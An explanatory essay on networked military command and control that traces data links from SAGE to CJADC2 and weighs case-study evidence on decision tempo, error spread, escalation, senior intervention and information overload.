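# Networked Command and Control: Decision Tempo, the Spread of Errors and Escalation Risk

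## What networked command and control is and how it developed

Command and control is a commander's direction of military forces. The term also covers the people, procedures and equipment that make this possible. Command and control is networked when computers pass reports between sensors, headquarters and weapons over digital links, so that an aircraft or vehicle that one unit detects appears within seconds on the screens of many others. The United States built the first large network of this kind in the 1950s to defend North America against bombers. Networks for ships, fighter aircraft and ground units followed, and the United States now plans to connect them all to one another and to allied forces.

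### What a headquarters does

A headquarters turns reports into orders. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) describe how a commander and staff gather and analyse information, take stock of their forces and make a plan before issuing instructions. The commander and staff then coordinate the units, watch the results and judge whether the plan is working.

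Before data links, reports travelled by voice, telephone and paper. A radar operator read out a range and bearing, someone at the other end wrote the figures down or marked them in grease pencil on a plotting board, and an officer looked at the board. Each step took time, and the listener could mishear a digit. A data link is a radio network that removes those steps by passing digital reports from one unit's computer to another's.

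*Network Centric Warfare* (1999), a book by Alberts, Garstka and Stein from the Pentagon's command and control research programme, compares radio requests with automatic reporting. A unit that wants supplies or supporting fire usually has to ask by radio, and it spends much of the call explaining where it is. The US Navy's F-18 fighters, by contrast, automatically reported their remaining fuel and weapons to the aircraft carrier over a link called Link 4A. Without the pilot having to say anything, the staff could send an aircraft that still had bombs to a second target, move one that was short of fuel up the landing queue, and start the slow work of bringing fresh weapons up from the magazines. With a spoken report, though, the person writing it down could ask the sender to check anything that seemed strange.

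### One radar contact, from detection to order

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, heading for the ship at 450 knots. The aircraft will be overhead in a little over five minutes, and the crew have less time than that to respond if it carries missiles.

A radar first picks up only an echo, which might come from a flock of birds or a patch of rough sea. If echoes from successive sweeps line up along a path that an aircraft could fly, the computer opens a track, which is a record of the object's number, position, speed and identity. The identity starts as "unknown". To identify the object, the crew use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft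 may have a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, and a civil airliner has no secret military codes. So the crew also check airline schedules, the aircraft's height and course, and any radar signals it gives off.

The ship's computer now sends the track over the data link. Each receiving computer has to match the report against the tracks it already holds, and a bad match makes one aircraft show up as two, or two aircraft as one. This matching produces the common operating picture, the shared display of friendly, enemy and unknown objects built from many units' reports. Everyone sees roughly the same picture, but they may not all have checked it. For example, the crew of a second ship with no radar contact of its own might see the first ship's track marked hostile and mention it by voice to a third ship. The third ship's crew may now believe that two ships have judged the aircraft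 hostile when only one has. This is double counting, the treatment of one piece of evidence as several because it arrived by several routes. A related problem is common-mode error, in which one fault, say in a clock that several systems share, makes supposedly separate checks fail together.

Then someone must decide whether to keep watching, warn the aircraft by radio, send a fighter to look, or fire. The steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result are called the kill chain. A mistaken strike on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire.

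The amount of decision-making left to people varies. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability is a network that lets one ship fire at a target using another ship's radar data, and Alberts and colleagues describe two ways of running it. In the first, the computer works out which ships can hit each incoming target, and the commander chooses the weapon and when to fire. In the second, meant for attacks that come too fast for the commander to make those choices, the computer assigns weapons to targets itself.

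A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person keeps formal authority. Its typical hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Hawkins and Kott, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expect inexperienced officers to rely on AI advice more readily, and experienced ones to reject it in favour of their own judgment. They add that experienced officers might have more to gain from it, because people who know one good method tend to overlook a better one. They offer no experiment to support this.

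### Tempo and Boyd's cycle

Speed in war matters mainly relative to the enemy's. The best-known explanation comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US fighter pilot who spent his retirement applying what he knew about air combat to war in general. He presented his argument as a talk, which began at 90 minutes and grew to 327 slides. It was published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

Boyd described fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. According to *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of U.S. Marine Corps doctrine, a force observes by taking in information about itself, its surroundings and its enemy. It orients by using estimates and judgments to turn that information into a picture of the situation. It then decides what to do, acts, and observes the results, which starts the cycle again.

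Tempo is the rate at which a force completes such cycles relative to its opponent. Boyd advised forces to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" (quoted in Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2013, *Tactics 101 091*). If one side needs two hours to complete a cycle and the other needs six, the faster side has acted three times by the time the slower side's first order takes effect, and that order responds to a situation that no longer exists. The slower side then has to start observing again, further behind than before, and its confusion grows.

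Networks speed up observing, and they shorten the step from decision to action by carrying orders digitally. Orienting is harder to speed up because it depends on how people interpret the information. If a force has misread the situation, a faster cycle leads it to act on that misreading sooner.

Some military writers use "tempo" more loosely. Alberts and colleagues use it to mean the pace of activity in the battle, without comparing it to an opponent's. They define a separate and more exact measure, speed of command, as the time a headquarters takes to recognise and understand a situation, weigh the options, choose one and turn it into orders.

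### Three routes to escalation

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line, for instance by bombing the enemy's home territory for the first time, because it expects to gain or fears losing otherwise.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not realise that the enemy will see it as escalation. Suppose one side destroys a radar that it believes is part of the local air defences, but the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. The attacker considers the strike routine, while to the enemy it looks like preparation for nuclear war.

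Accidental escalation comes from an error or an unauthorised act, as when a crew shoots down an airliner that it has mistaken for a bomber, or a unit fires without orders. The airliner case is accidental rather than inadvertent, even though the officer meant to fire, because the officer misidentified the target rather than misjudging how the other side would take the attack. A false track in a shared picture therefore leads most directly to accidental escalation. Haste also contributes to inadvertent escalation, since it leaves less time to ask what a target means to the enemy.

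### From SAGE to CJADC2

The US Air Force opened the first centre of its Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, in 1958. Radars sent data over telephone lines to very large computers, which turned it into aircraft tracks, and operators at screens used the tracks to guide fighters towards approaching aircraft. The system was semi-automatic in that the computers maintained the picture of the airspace and people decided how to respond. The missile warning systems that came next left operators far less time to decide.

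The US Navy had a similar problem in a smaller space. In the early 1960s its Naval Tactical Data System put computers aboard ships, and Link 11 let those ships exchange tracks. One station on the network called on each of the others in turn to transmit.

National leaders wanted to follow and direct forces anywhere. The Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) dates from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and lasted until the mid-1990s. Hawkins and Kott describe it as a sprawling collection of computer programs that multiple agencies worked on. The ambition went well beyond what the machines could do. In a 1969 speech, General William Westmoreland, then US Army chief of staff, predicted an automated battlefield that commanders would see completely and continuously, as Reynolds (2022) recounts in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*.

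Link 16, which entered service in the 1980s and 1990s, is now the standard link for US and allied air operations. It divides each second into 128 time slots and gives each participant its own slots for transmitting. No station has to prompt the others to transmit, so the rest can continue if one is lost. Link 16 also encrypts its messages, and its hopping between radio frequencies makes it hard to jam.

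Ground units joined these networks later, because there are so many of them and because hills and buildings block their radios. Their networks rely mainly on friendly units reporting their own positions. The US Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) opens with a short story about such a system. A battalion commander watches his platoons move as green symbols on a map and orders one of them to turn up a small valley that looks like an ideal approach. The lieutenant there sees a thicket of thorns that the map does not show. When the US Army invaded Iraq in 2003, it had a real system like this, Blue Force Tracker, in many of its vehicles (blue is the map colour for friendly units). It showed where friendly units were, but it showed enemy units only if somebody had entered them.

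Attempts to go further have often disappointed, and Reynolds traces two of them. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a decade-long, billion-dollar Pentagon research effort that began in the early 1980s, included an AI system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The Army's Future Combat System, from the late 1990s, was meant to connect a whole new force through one command network. In 2012 the research organisation RAND judged it largely a failure. One of its faults was that the command software had difficulty fusing reports automatically into a common operating picture.

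The current US plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), has the same aim on a larger scale. "Joint" means all the services, "combined" means allies too, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The strategy the Pentagon summarised in early 2022 has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", which resemble a shorter version of Boyd's cycle. According to Reynolds, most of the work at that time went into cloud computing and getting the services' systems to exchange data at all. AI software such as Maven, which picks out possible targets from sensor data, has since become part of the effort.

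### The theory of network-centric warfare

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka supplied the theory in January 1998, in an article for *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. The 1999 book, of which Garstka was also an author, enlarged on it. They held that linking sensors, decision makers and weapons adds fighting power beyond what each ship, aircraft or tank has by itself. The argument is a causal chain:

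1. Better links connect more units, more reliably.
2. Connected units share more information, and by comparing reports they improve its quality.
3. Sharing gives them a common awareness of the situation.
4. With that awareness, units can coordinate among themselves, which the theory calls self-synchronisation.
5. Headquarters decide faster, because they spend less time finding out what is happening and can give shorter orders.
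6. The force achieves more, with fewer losses.

Self-synchronisation, the least familiar link, lets units act together without waiting for an order from above. Alberts and colleagues say it requires two or more well-connected units, a shared picture, and rules about what each should do in a given situation. If tanks report their fuel and ammunition automatically, for instance, a supply unit following an agreed rule can send a truck before anyone asks for it.

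The steps in the middle of the chain are only loosely ordered. AFCEA, a military communications association, summarises the 2001 version as saying that shared awareness produces both self-synchronisation and faster command, so neither has to come first. Groh, at the Army War College, lists four tenets of the theory in *Network-Centric Warfare*. Speed of command is not one of them, though he treats it as a likely benefit.

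Its proponents put the chain forward as a set of hypotheses. The Department of Defense's *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), a report to Congress, lists what was still unknown, including the conditions under which shared information becomes shared awareness, and barriers such as information overload. Alberts and colleagues admitted that network-centric warfare was, when they wrote, "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality". Much of their case came from companies such as retailers, which they thought had already gained from similar networks. Hammes, a Marine colonel, replied to the 1998 article in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, where he pointed to the same reliance on business studies and to a prediction that the owner of such networks would totally dominate the battlefield. The comparison with business is weak in one respect, since a shop's stock system rarely faces an opponent trying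 to destroy it or feed it false reports.

Alberts and colleagues present "tight coupling" between command and the control of weapons as a benefit, because it turns shared awareness quickly into fighting power. Researchers who study industrial accidents use the same term for the same property, but they treat it as a danger because it leaves little time or slack to stop a fault in one part of a system from reaching the next.

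The three men warned that in a complex, fast-moving battle a small change in conditions can produce a very large change in behaviour. They observed that existing methods of command had at times slowed the tempo to minimise mistakes. They thought those methods unsuited to an age of plentiful information, but acknowledged that keeping the protection against mistakes at a faster tempo remained a challenge.

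## How much faster networks made decisions

The theory of network-centric warfare predicts that better links give a force a shared picture, and that the shared picture speeds up its decisions. Several of the best-known attempts to measure this came from a series of case studies funded by the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which had made the theory the core of its plan for remaking the US armed forces. *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* (Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues, 2005), the Army War College's contribution, lists six that began in the summer of 2003. One dealt with naval special forces, and another with the British and American use of Blue Force Tracker in Iraq. RAND studied the certification exercise of a US Army brigade equipped with Strykers, which are eight-wheeled armoured vehicles.

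The office had a stake in the answer. John Garstka, who wrote the 1998 article with Cebrowski, monitored a further study for the office, RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), which dealt with air combat. The study thanks him for "significant personal contributions" and also thanks David Alberts, another of the theory's founders. RAND's standard response to such doubts is that its monographs undergo rigorous peer review and do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions.

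The sponsor's framework is a bigger concern than its money. It links concepts such as "degree of networking" and "quality of individual information" with arrows that are all positive, meaning that more of one thing brings more of the next. It has no arrow for false reports that spread or for too many messages slowing people down. Researchers who used it could find that the links were weaker than predicted, but they were unlikely to find that more of one thing sometimes reduced the next.

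### Fighter pilots with and without Link 16

The cleanest comparison comes from the air. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) to find out what Link 16 did for its F-15 fighters. Some of the F-15s had voice radio only, and others had voice radio and Link 16. They flew in groups of two to eight against equal or larger groups, up to eight against sixteen, by day and by night. In every case an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, directed them. The opposing fighters had voice radio only and kept the same capability throughout. RAND reports the average number of enemy aircraft "destroyed" for each F-15 lost:

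| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

The aircraft, opponents and radar support were the same on both sides of the comparison, so the link is the most likely cause of the difference. The sponsor's interest matters little here because the Air Force had collected the figures years earlier.

RAND's explanation of why Link 16 helped so much starts with the limits of voice radio. Only one person can speak on a channel at a time, and an AWACS controller can read out about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. A four-against-four fight involves nine aircraft, counting the AWACS, so reading out every position takes about half a minute. By then the first positions are badly out of date, because a jet at 450 knots covers more than two kilometres in ten seconds. RAND treated any position more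 than ten seconds old as useless. Link 16 can send all nine positions almost at once and show them on a screen in the cockpit.

The researchers then scored the information available to each pilot in one typical engagement. A position less than one second old counted for one point, one between one and ten seconds old for a quarter of a point, and anything older for nothing. A link that updates continuously was bound to score well on this scale. The scores measure what the equipment could deliver to a pilot, not how much of it the pilot took in.

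The evidence about decision speed is even weaker. RAND formally interviewed two pilots who had flown with Link 16, one of them a key participant in the Air Force's project, and discussed its findings with four more. The pilots described voice-only combat as hard mental work. They had to turn each spoken report into a position and a speed and guess where that aircraft would be in a few seconds, all while listening to the next report. With Link 16 they could see where everybody was. RAND drew a timeline in which gathering information and understanding the situation take much less time with Link 16, leaving the pilot time to spare. The timeline illustrates what the pilots said, because nobody had timed those stages in flight.

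The pilots said they used some of the spare time to weigh more options and some to make more decisions before fuel ran low, not necessarily to decide sooner. They also described new tactics. A wingman, who would normally guard the leader, could attack as well. A pilot could use another aircraft's radar data to get into a good position before that pilot and the enemy had detected each other on their own radars. Several pilots could set an ambush, with one chasing an enemy towards others who had switched off their radars and whose positions only their own side could see.

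RAND overstates its evidence when it says that interviews with six pilots verify its chain of inference from better links to more kills. All six were experienced with the new system, and their recollections cannot separate the effect of quicker decisions from that of better tactics. RAND acknowledges that it had no measurements of how pilots gained awareness and made decisions during the fights, and it recommends further studies of this. The sorties are strong evidence that Link 16 made F-15s more effective, but they provide much less evidence about decision tempo.

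### The advance on Baghdad

Cammons and colleagues had no comparison force that fought the same campaign without the new equipment, so they asked officers to compare the invasion of Iraq with their own earlier experience. They studied V Corps, the senior US Army headquarters in the field, and its leading division, the 3rd Infantry Division, from 20 March to 9 April 2003. Just before the war, both had received Blue Force Tracker, extra satellite radio capacity and new sensors, including the Hunter unmanned aircraft.

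The team interviewed more than fifty people for about two hours each and sent a web survey to 1,875 officers, of whom 539 (29 per cent) replied. The methods chapter gives the number of replies as 534. The survey opened at the end of August 2004, more than sixteen months after Baghdad fell, so the respondents were a self-selected minority recalling a quick victory.

The theory promises a "dramatic" gain in effectiveness from a "robustly" networked force. The team took both words out of its hypothesis because it could not measure them, and the officers reported a gain that was only moderate. On speed they were more positive, and commanders said that they had made better decisions more quickly. The interviews suggest several reasons:

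- Commanders could keep moving. Division and corps headquarters traditionally stop, set up their radios and leapfrog one another forward. In 2003 the two commanders worked mostly from armoured vehicles with satellite links, and for the first nine days most of the division's command posts were on the move.
- Conversations could start further along. Since everybody could see where friendly units were, nobody had to spend radio time asking.
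- Staffs at corps and division spent less time collecting reports and more time analysing them.
- Commanders skipped a step. Most said that they chose a course of action themselves and had the staff work out how to support it, where normally the staff would have developed several for them to compare.

Only some of this depended on the shared display. Officers named voice radio as their main way of understanding events, especially the satellite channel on which the corps and division commanders talked while others listened in. A blue symbol on a map gave a unit's position, but someone still had to explain what the unit was doing and how the fight was going. The hierarchy did not flatten as the theory's advocates had expected, because the experience of senior commanders and staffs still counted for a great deal.

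Officers whose units had the new systems rated their grasp of the battlefield higher than before the war, while officers without them rated theirs lower. The Army had given the equipment mainly to combat units, and many supply and support units went without, so the two groups differed in more than their equipment. The 3rd Infantry Division's support command, for example, received 19 of the 384 convoy-tracking sets it was due. Supply convoys strung out behind a fast advance would probably have understood the battlefield less well than the tank battalions even with the same equipment.

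To show how well connected the Army's division commander was, the study contrasts him with his counterpart in the 1st Marine Division. The Marine commander ran his division from a single Humvee, with an unencrypted satellite phone and a map on the vehicle's side that an aide updated by rubbing out enemy symbols. He clearly had worse information, but the Marines reached Baghdad in the same three weeks. The study does not pursue this comparison, but the similar pace suggests that the speed of the campaign owed a lot to advantages both divisions had, such as training, air support and a weak opponent. It does not prove that the links were useless, because the Marines faced different enemy units on a different route.

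The study calls Iraqi forces "largely inept and ineffective" and notes that Iraq made only limited attempts to jam satellite navigation and never tried to disrupt the American networks. It also warns that its results may not apply in cities or against a more capable enemy. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded V Corps, told the researchers that a well-informed commander can make a mistake and recover from it before the enemy recognizes it. This is Boyd's argument about relative speed, and it depends on an enemy who is slow to notice. Wallace was also one of the study's three peer reviewers, chosen for his command experience, so he was reviewing an account of his own campaign.

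### Objective Peach

On 2 April 2003 the leading battalion of the 3rd Infantry Division seized a bridge over the Euphrates, south-west of Baghdad, that planners had labelled Objective Peach. Weapons and Warfare's *Objective Peach*, an unofficial popular history, reports that the commander, Lieutenant Colonel Marcone, had the whole battalion across by five in the afternoon, and that five companies of tanks and infantry had formed a single defensive line before dark. They expected a major counterattack, but for several hours only small groups of Iraqis attacked, and Marcone concluded that nothing larger was coming. The small groups were probing for weak points while the Iraqi 10th Armoured Brigade gathered for what the account calls the most powerful Iraqi counterattack of the war.

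The battalion held the bridge but reportedly had little warning of the enemy brigade, even though a brigade is large and the battalion was part of the most heavily networked ground force that had ever gone to war. Cammons and colleagues do not discuss the battle, but they explain how this could happen.

The Army had installed Blue Force Tracker down to company level, but information about the enemy travelled separately, on an intelligence system that relied on a ground radio network. The division set up that network for a brigade only when the brigade had halted for more than two hours, and extended it to the battalions only when the halt was longer than eight. Because the plan was to keep moving, the intelligence system did not work at brigade level and below for most of the offensive. Satellite radios might have filled the gap, but they went no lower than brigade level. Officers at battalion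 level and below said their connections to other units were about the same as in their previous experience, while officers above them reported an improvement.

Units had trouble sending reports up as well as down the chain of command, because they were so far apart that a battalion often could not pass on what its scouts saw. One officer complained of attacking blind for lack of intelligence from division. Another said that the soldiers doing the fighting were in effect collecting information for the headquarters above them. Even senior officers had a poorer picture of the enemy than their training exercises had led them to expect, partly because the Iraqis abandoned their expected formations within a day and fought from towns.

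Marcone told Cammons and colleagues that Blue Force Tracker had helped him make better decisions more quickly. Knowing exactly where his own companies were would have helped him cross the river and arrange a defence, even though the tracker could not show him the enemy forces gathering on the other side. In terms of Boyd's cycle, the network had sped up a battalion commander's observation of his own side far more than his observation of the enemy.

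### Mogadishu and Tal Afar

Supporters of networking often cite two attempts to rescue helicopter crews under fire. RAND compared them in a 2007 report, which Government Executive summarised in *Contrasting rescue missions show effects of networked military communications*.

In Mogadishu, Somalia, in 1993, the ground troops sent to a crashed Black Hawk had paper maps and no satellite navigation. Officers in helicopters tried to direct them through the streets, but the troops got lost. Some groups were on different radio frequencies and could not speak to each other, while others shared crowded frequencies and drowned each other out. Helicopter gunship crews hesitated to fire close to the crash because they were unsure where the Americans were. The battle lasted 15 hours, and 18 Americans died.

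In 2004, insurgents near Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, shot down a small reconnaissance helicopter working with a Stryker unit. The unit's commander saw the helicopter's symbol on the Blue Force Tracker screen and sent a team, which reached the injured pilots within five minutes. Video from a drone then showed a large group of insurgents closing in on the site. The commander sent reinforcements, who drove through narrow streets under fire without losing their way and arrived within 30 minutes. The commander knew where every friendly vehicle was, so aircraft were able to attack insurgents very close to the Americans. The operation took less than three hours, and no Americans died.

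The difference between 15 hours and three is large, but the two cases differ in much besides the network. The Strykers had armour, while most of the vehicles in Mogadishu had none, and the troops in Mogadishu faced a far larger enemy force. RAND's analysts reply that the slow rescue partly caused this, because every hour of delay gave more gunmen time to arrive. That is a fair point, and it would mean that a simple correction for enemy strength hides some of the network's effect, but the difference in armour remains. The five-minute arrival must also have depended on how close the nearest Strykers were when the helicopter fell, which the comparison does not show. The network's role is easiest to accept for the specific failures it fixes, such as getting lost, being unable to talk to another unit and not daring to fire near friendly troops.

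RAND's *Networked Forces in Stability Operations* also made a wider comparison of three formations that served in the same part of northern Iraq. The 101st Airborne Division had only limited digital communications, while two Stryker brigades had digital networks. The report concluded that leadership, training and tactics mattered as much as networking. This finding deserves some extra weight because the Pentagon's programme existed to show the value of networking.

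### Why faster links need not bring faster decisions

None of these studies put a stopwatch on the separate steps between seeing a target and acting on it. The total depends on all of them. If the steps follow one another, the time the kill chain takes is a sum:

total time = detection + analysis + approval + any further steps

If detection, analysis and approval each take 60 minutes, a decision takes 180 minutes. A sensor network that makes detection ten times faster cuts the total to 6 + 60 + 60 = 126 minutes, a reduction of 30 per cent. Even instant detection would leave 120 minutes. Making all three steps just twice as fast would cut the total to 90 minutes. Computer designers call this relationship Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*k* of the old one, and can never fall below 1 − *p* of it.

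The sum assumes that each step waits for the one before. If analysts can start on partial reports, or a commander can approve a type of target in advance, the steps overlap and the total is shorter. The sum also assumes that targets come one at a time, so it overstates the benefit of a faster sensor. With the same figures, if one team of analysts needs an hour for each target and the network now finds a target every six minutes, ten arrive in the first hour, and the tenth waits about eight hours before analysts start on it. The later targets take much longer from detection to decision than they did before the improvement, and many will have moved in the meantime.

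In the 2003 Iraq war, network links did not shorten every step in attacking a target. V Corps used its Hunter drones to find targets, and the pictures reached the headquarters immediately. Aircraft could act on them at once, but artillery strikes took longer because someone first had to convert positions in the image into exact ground coordinates.

Getting permission to strike could take longer than sending the information. Cammons and colleagues found that aircraft were usually the quickest way to hit targets that drones found ahead of the ground forces. For returning fire against Iraqi guns, however, aircraft were the least responsive choice because too many control restrictions applied to them, so V Corps relied on its own artillery. Radars located the enemy guns, and software called ADOCS let staff check and assign each target quickly. Putting the intelligence analysts in the same command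 post as the people who assigned artillery and aircraft contributed as much to the system's success as bandwidth did.

Writing orders was another bottleneck. The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003* recounts that staffs often failed to keep up with the campaign on paper because events overtook their orders before they had finished writing them. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Kennedy, an operations officer in the 1st Marine Division, stopped waiting for the orders and worked from the preliminary warnings. To reduce the same delay, the 3rd Infantry Division, which was used to stopping and gathering its commanders to hand out changes of plan, rehearsed issuing them over satellite radio in Kuwait before the invasion.

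In both divisions, much of the time saved came from people dropping or rearranging a step, with or without a new link. Commanders who chose a course of action without asking the staff for alternatives also saved time this way. Cammons and colleagues treat this saving as a benefit of knowing the situation well, but skipping the alternatives also removes a chance for a staff officer to notice that the commander has misread the situation.

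## Who decides: senior intervention and information overload

The satellite channel that American generals in Iraq used to confer can just as easily connect a president to a battalion. A senior leader who can see a small unit and speak to it may start giving it orders, and the officer on the spot then has to wait for those orders or argue with them. Better links can also slow a headquarters down even when no senior leader intervenes, because if reports arrive faster than the staff can read them, somebody has to spend time deciding which ones matter.

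### Helicopters over Vietnam

Helicopters gave senior American commanders in Vietnam a view of their subordinates' battles. *Leadership* (2016), an article on the popular military website StrategyPage, describes a battalion commander running a fight on the ground while the commanders of his brigade, division and corps circled overhead, offering advice or giving orders. By the 1960s, a telephone call from the White House could also be patched through to him. The article names no unit or battle, but Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), a history of command from ancient Greece onwards, covers the same habit more fully in a chapter titled "The helicopter and the computer".

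Most fights in Vietnam involved a company or a battalion, so generals had few large movements to direct and plenty of time to watch small units. From the air, a general could see more ground than the captain below him, but he could not see an enemy under the trees, and every question he asked distracted the captain from the fight.

### The Mayaguez

In May 1975 the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had just taken power in Cambodia, seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, with its captain and 38 crewmen. President Gerald Ford and his advisers struggled over how to respond for the next three days, according to HistoryNet. At one point the White House was making decisions about individual boats.

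American aircraft had orders to stop boats moving between the island of Koh Tang, where the *Mayaguez* lay at anchor, and the mainland. They had already sunk some when a pilot reported a fishing boat with people on deck who might be Caucasian. His report went up to the White House, where officials decided against sinking the boat, which turned out to be carrying the ship's crew.

The next morning Marines landed on Koh Tang to rescue the crew, who were no longer there, and met far more resistance than they had expected. When the Cambodians released the crew, Washington considered the mission over and ordered American forces to stop attacking and withdraw. The Marines were still under fire and could not leave without help, but helicopters bringing reinforcements turned back until the Marine commander on the island persuaded his superiors that he needed them.

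Forty-one Americans died in the operation, 23 of them in an accidental helicopter crash. Writers disagree about how far to blame Washington. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) quotes the author Ralph Wetterhahn, who described the fight as "micromanaged from no less than the office of the President". Christopher Lamb, whose book HistoryNet considers the definitive account, disputes this. In a U.S. Department of War summary of his lessons, Lamb says that questioning the commander's intent would quickly have revealed the false assumptions behind the operation, but that such give and take was largely absent. He adds that the withdrawal left three Marines behind on the island, where the Cambodians are believed to have executed them.

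The two views fit different parts of the crisis. Washington did control the aircraft closely. The assault, however, suffered from too little argument between the levels of command, even though subordinates could have used the same links to raise doubts as quickly as they received orders.

### Decisions that belong at the top

The White House had a good claim to decide about the fishing boat. The pilot could see the boat, but it was not his job to weigh the lives of 39 captives against the risk of letting the Cambodians hide them on the mainland. Governments deliberately reserve some decisions for senior officials, especially strikes that could kill many civilians or draw another country into a war. An extra approval takes time, but for such strikes the delay may be justified.

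American drone strikes against suspected terrorists give a rough idea of what the extra approvals achieve. Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) recounts that the armed Predator drone began as a way round military bureaucracy, and that improvised coordination led to some tragic errors. The Obama administration added many layers of oversight to control the error rate. Civilian casualty rates rose when the Trump administration tried to reduce this oversight, but the locations and intensity of the strikes also changed, so lighter oversight may explain only part of the rise. Lindsay does not treat the added layers as a solution either, and concludes that the system grew more complex without providing a lasting decisive advantage.

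### Why more information creates more demand

Overload can build up without any leader choosing to interfere. Van Creveld describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty about the enemy, the ground and one's own troops. How much information a headquarters needs to be certain depends on its task. A headquarters that plans every company's movements needs much more than one that gives each brigade a town to capture, because it has to know about every company.

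An army that is short of information can either collect and process more of it, which takes more channels and a larger headquarters, or divide the task into parts that units carry out largely on their own, so that headquarters needs to know less. Van Creveld argues that armies that divided the task have generally done better, whatever the technology of their day.

In Vietnam the US command mostly tried to collect more information. It had no front line to measure progress by, so it asked units for figures on enemy dead and much else, and used computers to compile them. The figures led to further questions, so demand for information grew with the supply. This can happen even if every officer involved is sensible. Asking a question takes almost no effort, but a unit has to find the answer and somebody at headquarters has to read it. Headquarters will also soon expect hourly reports once units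 can send them.

Hiring more people to read the reports also causes delays. A staff of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. A large headquarters cannot have everyone consult everyone, so it splits into sections with chiefs, and reports then wait for the chiefs to read them.

In *The Command or Control Dilemma* (1997), Roman, a US Air Force intelligence officer, takes up van Creveld's point that the functions of command stay the same while the means of carrying them out (organisations, procedures and technology) change. Roman thinks technology had advanced far ahead of the other two. He divides Boyd's cycle into a loop for gathering information and a loop for making decisions, and argues that a force gets into trouble when one runs much faster than the other.

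The foreword to his paper gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions, ran to 5,000 pages and took 72 hours. General Merrill McPeak, then head of the Air Force, complained: "We have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon." Planning centrally, on a single schedule, kept the bombers, escorts and refuelling tankers of several countries from getting in one another's way. But it also meant that aircraft flew missions planners had begun to work out days earlier, against an enemy who might have moved.

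### Command posts after digitisation

A similar imbalance appeared on the ground, in battalion command posts. The US Army began putting digital systems into them in about 1995 to speed up information and decisions. For *Network Centric Operations and the Brigade Unit of Action*, Minami, an Army major, and Rhodes, an engineer at MIT, interviewed officers, most of them captains who had commanded companies in Iraq and Afghanistan or run the daily work of a command post. They found that command posts had instead grown larger, more hierarchical and more bureaucratic, and that information often took longer than desired to pass from one level to the next.

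They explain the growth in staff as a loop. A new system needs operators, so the staff grows. A larger staff needs more supervisors and more space, and both slow the movement of information inside the post. People then feel short of information and ask for more staff. But a larger staff can also work shorter shifts, and people who are less tired make fewer mistakes.

The two researchers built this loop into a computer simulation of 1995 to 2007. When they raised the supply of new systems from none to one a month, information flow became much worse inside the command post and slightly worse between posts. When they cut the levels a report must pass through from four to one, the flow between posts improved enormously and the flow inside hardly changed.

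These results are weak evidence, because the researchers chose the strength of each effect in the model themselves. Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. The researchers describe a ten-point scale for the quality of information flow, on which 5 is normal, but their graph of flow between posts has an axis that runs to 60. The captains' accounts of real command posts deserve more weight, although nobody timed messages there to check them.

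Minami and Rhodes recommend keeping only the systems that justify the people needed to run them, giving one person several jobs, and letting units at the same level share reports with each other. They would also let lower units take the intelligence they need from a common database instead of waiting for a higher headquarters to send it, which was the usual practice.

### Mission command

Armies call van Creveld's preferred remedy mission command. A commander's orders state the aim and leave the method to subordinates. For example, a commander might order a captain to hold a bridge until the division has crossed, instead of giving a position for every tank. If the enemy comes from an unexpected direction, the captain knows the aim and can move the tanks without asking. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) quotes the official American definition, under which leaders "delegate decisions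 to subordinates wherever possible".

Networks can support mission command, because a captain who can see the neighbouring companies on a screen has less need to ask permission before moving. But a colonel can use the same screen to command the captain's tanks directly.

McGiffin, a US Army captain, thinks commanders delegated largely because they and their staffs were too far from the scouts and fighting troops to decide in time. Faster links and AI analysis cut the delay, so commanders no longer need to delegate to keep up. He concludes that US forces will have to modify mission command if they want the full benefit of the Pentagon's plan to join all its forces in one network. Roman drew the opposite lesson. He warned that the "seductiveness" of information technology draws forces towards central control and rigid hierarchies, when fast-moving war requires the reverse.

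McGiffin's reasoning depends on the links working. If an enemy jams them, junior officers will have to decide alone, and those who have always had instructions will have had little practice. Even with perfect links, Minami and Rhodes point out, pushing decisions down safely would be difficult because the US Army gives platoons and companies to its least experienced officers and posts its most experienced ones to brigade headquarters and above. They suggest that the Army should consider putting officers with three to six years' experience in charge of platoons and those with eight to twelve in charge of companies.

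### A Stryker brigade in Afghanistan

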